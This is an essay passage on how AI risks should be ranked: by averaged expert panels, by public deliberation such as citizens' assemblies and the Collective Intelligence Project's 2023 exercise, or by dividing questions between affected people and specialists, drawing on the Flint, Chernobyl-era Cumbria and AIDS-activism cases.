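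Many organizers lose the benefits of including affected people by having panelists rate risks alone and then averaging the ratings. Suppose 100 panelists rate the severity of automated welfare decisions from 1 to 5. Twenty of them have direct experience and choose 5, while the other 80 choose 2. The average is 2.6. A panel in which 40 people chose 2 and 60 chose 3 would have the same average, although its members nearly agreed. A median would be worse for the first panel, because it would be 2 even if the 20 had also chosen 2.

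If the 20 could explain that official figures omit everyone who gave up on appealing, the other 80 might move to 4, which would raise the average to 4.2. The 20 might also learn from the discussion that they had blamed the software for a clerk's mistakes, and lower their own ratings. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of an evaluator who spots a privacy risk because she knows of other data that someone could combine with an AI system's output. If she works alone, her colleagues learn nothing from her, and the organizers may treat her rating as noise.

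Recruiting more people of her race or sex wouldn't solve this problem, and the organizers might wrongly believe that they had included her knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups, asking people for reasons as well as ratings, and publishing the disagreement along with the result. They also suggest limiting who discusses what with whom, because arguments take time and can cause friction. The aim is for people to meet opposing views where these are most useful.

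Saeri and colleagues already did some of this with their Delphi panel by showing members one another's unsigned comments between rounds. Anonymity protects junior members from pressure, but it can also hide that a dissenter has seen the harm firsthand.

A wider panel mainly improves reliability. It may also reduce the wrong done to people whom earlier panels ignored, if the new members get a proper hearing. But the organizers still choose the members, the list of risks and the scale. Community leaders are often better educated and better connected than the people they speak for, so Táíwò's objection applies to them too.

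### Public deliberation

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to judge the recommendations of existential risk specialists. They propose assemblies where people from around the world deliberate about the futures they prefer, surveys of public values, and more diversity among the field's members. Deliberative assemblies would consider policies for reducing risk, which would then need approval from a wider group of citizens, who will have to live with the risk.

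Proponents of giving affected people a part in the ranking argue partly from fairness, since humanity's survival concerns everyone. They also expect better decisions, and cite a model by Hong and Page in which a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of individually better ones. The model assumes that members can recognize a better answer once somebody proposes it. A group designing an appeal form can do this by trying each version on claimants, but a group estimating the chance of extinction can't test its answers that way.

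Cremer and Kemp also think citizens would block extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia. They add that the public is often more cautious than its government, and that many experts complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If that caution extends to AI, giving the public more power could move unlikely but catastrophic risks up the ranking.

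The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early attempt to find out which AI risks the public would prioritize. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, matched to the national population by age, sex, income and region, took part online. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results.

The organizers asked participants what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". Participants saw two answers at a time and picked the one they preferred, and they could also add their own. Software then scored each answer by its ratio of wins to losses. The final pool contained 136 answers, 92 written by the organizers and 44 by participants.

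The top-ranked answer was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern. A call for sufficient regulation came second. The lowest-ranked answer was to scrap regulations and leave AI unchecked. When the organizers sorted the answers into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance scored higher than any specific kind of risk. Among the specific risks, people were most concerned about misuse, which included misinformation, hate speech and help with violence.

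These results aren't a ranking by severity and likelihood. Participants compared harms with ways of managing them, and someone can want better oversight without having decided whether discrimination is worse than cyberattacks. Some of the popular answers were also hard to vote against, such as the fourth-place answer, that AI should help people and not hurt them.

The framing also limited the results. The organizers wrote their 92 answers with tests of language models in mind, which left less room for harms that such tests can't measure. They removed answers they couldn't act on, including one that humankind shouldn't dabble in AI at all, so nobody could find out how many participants agreed with it. But the organizers' wording didn't decide everything, since participants had written all five of the top answers. The chance of this would have been about 0.3% if participants' and organizers'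 answers had been equally popular.

Six participants later met OpenAI staff. One compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which has led people to stop memorizing routes, and said she could see herself becoming dependent in the same way. A score can't convey such testimony. A representative sample will also include few people with direct experience of a rare harm. If one American in 500 had lost benefits because of faulty software, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two such people.

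#### Later exercises

The Collective Intelligence Project has since surveyed people around the world, with results in *How the World Lives with AI* and *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describe two exercises from late 2025, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a local assembly in Washington State. None of them set out to rank AI risks:

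| Exercise | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, first seven rounds | More than 6,000 people in 70 countries | Use of AI, trust in it and its effects on daily life |
| Global Dialogues, eighth round | 1,041 people in 64 countries | The economic future they want from AI |
| Stanford deliberation, October 2025 | 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado | Proposals in Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms |
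| Meta's forum, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents, and where users see most value in them |
| Snohomish County assembly | 40 residents chosen at random | How local government should use AI |

The Stanford exercise dealt most directly with diffuse harms, because the Colorado law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions. The forum Meta ran with Microsoft, PayPal and other companies shows how much the discussion depends on the question asked. People who spend their time discussing where AI agents are most valuable have less time to discuss the harm the agents might do.

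A Swiss assembly came closer to a ranking because its members had to choose priorities. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025. The organizers had written to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 volunteered for the assembly, and the organizers chose the members from these volunteers by weighted lottery.

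The members heard from AI specialists and politicians, identified eight groups of issues and reduced them to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from AI output, and responsible use. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 50% were that concerned about biased decisions. Neither concern became one of the five issues, although the members asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. They may have preferred issues that Switzerland could act on.

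Very few members were unemployed, and most lived in households with enough money or more, so the assembly was unlikely to hear from people with experience of automated welfare decisions. On average, members left with a more favourable view of AI. This may be because they had learned more about it, but the choice of speakers may also have influenced them. EPFL is a university that does AI research, and one of its professors gave the introductory lecture. The assembly then asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have wanted this funding even if another organization had run the event.

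#### What lay people can judge

Assembly members usually start with little technical knowledge, so they depend on the people who teach them. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) adds that diagnosing a technical incident takes speed, specialist training and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. Xiyue would instead ask assemblies to decide what society values and how much risk it will accept. They could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether the officials acted properly.

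It makes sense to ask the public how much risk is acceptable, because technical training doesn't answer that question. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that the people in charge of facilities for hazardous experiments choose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists apply their personal standards. A physicist may be able to show that an experiment has less than a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, but non-physicists can reasonably disagree about whether that is low enough.

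Public deliberation therefore contributes mainly to a ranking's legitimacy. It can make the ranking more reliable where public values or everyday experience are relevant, but it does little for people who suffered a rare harm and whom nobody believed. Legitimacy also depends on who runs the process. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI labs and national governments. Landemore argues that it could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Independence would remove some pressures, but organizers who want to slow AI have as much reason as an AI company to choose a question that favours the answer they want.

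### Dividing the work

Another approach gives different parts of the ranking to different people. Affected people would help set the severity scale and describe how systems fail, while specialists would estimate the technical likelihoods. Cremer and Kemp similarly recommend that researchers separate the science of extinction risk from the ethics of extinction, though they accept that some questions need both.

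Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers give a 10% chance that a faulty update will stop five million benefit payments for a month. They also expect the same software to stop 50,000 payments wrongly for six months each. If a panel simply counts the months without payment, the update is worse:

- Faulty update: 0.10 × 5,000,000 × 1 = 500,000 months
- Individual errors: 50,000 × 6 = 300,000 months

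Claimants might then explain that most families can borrow enough for one month but many lose their homes by the sixth. If the panel decides that a six-month stop is 15 times as bad as a one-month stop, the individual errors count for 50,000 × 15 = 750,000 and rank above the update, even though the engineers' estimates haven't changed.

A food bank manager might change it again by pointing out that families can't all borrow at once, so a month without payment would be twice as bad if it happened to five million households together. The update would then count for 1,000,000. Neither the claimants nor the manager would need to know how the software works.

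In Flint, Michigan, residents and scientists combined different kinds of knowledge to test the city's water. The city changed its water source in April 2014, and within a month residents complained of discoloured, foul-smelling water. According to Táíwò, the state's environmental agency, which had 50 trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that kept the reported lead level within federal limits by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents couldn't measure lead themselves, so they joined scientists who had laboratories, and they gave their neighbours sampling kits. The tests showed that the report was wrong.

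Táíwò uses Flint to illustrate his alternative to deference. The residents needed laboratories and clean water more than officials who honoured their experience. Deferring to people by race wouldn't have helped, since the emergency manager in charge of the change was Black, like many of the residents. Exposing the problem didn't solve it either, and the campaign continued for years before the state agreed to a $600 million settlement.

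### Who decides what counts as technical

In Flint, officials and residents argued about how much lead was in the water, which looks like a technical question. If the agency could have reserved technical questions for its own scientists, residents would have had no right to challenge its figures. The main weakness of dividing the work this way is that the people who decide which questions count as technical can use that power to protect their own mistakes.

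Fazelpour and Fleisher reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only when a question has no objective answer. When doctors disagree about how to label clinical data, for example, their reasons can be informative. People who test whether an AI system would help with a biological attack need both technical knowledge and an understanding of what an attacker could probably do.

The sociologist Brian Wynne described a similar problem among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Its scientists first expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, based on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it. But plants could still absorb it from the acidic, peaty soils of the hills, and some farms remained under restrictions for decades.

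The scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might keep caesium out of the grass. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the hills would do badly in pens, and the scientists eventually abandoned the work for that reason. The farmers' practical knowledge affected a technical experiment, but they couldn't have worked out from watching their sheep how caesium behaves in peat.

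American AIDS activists went further in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as the sociologist Steven Epstein described. They learned enough science and statistics to argue with researchers about the design of drug trials. Many researchers wanted to exclude patients who were taking other drugs, to make the results easier to interpret. Activists answered that desperate patients would take other drugs anyway and hide it, which would spoil the results. Researchers loosened some of the rules, and activists gained seats on committees that planned the trials. But the activists who had mastered the science grew apart from the others, much as one would expect from Táíwò's account of selection.

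These cases support dividing up the questions more than separating the people who answer them. Engineers can lead on whether a model can design a pathogen, and claimants on how a stopped payment affects a family, but each group should be able to challenge the other's answer and get a reasoned reply. A panel could also publish the ranking under several severity scales, so that readers can see which risks' places in it depend on values.

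Dividing the work this way could make the ranking more reliable and give affected people a proper hearing. The ranking's legitimacy would still depend on how the panel chose the people it heard from, and a random survey of affected people would be a useful check on the accounts the panel heard.

People born in the future will have to live with whatever AI has done to institutions by then, but they can't take part in any of these arrangements. A panel could appoint someone to speak for them, but that person would have to guess what they would want, and the people being represented could never object.
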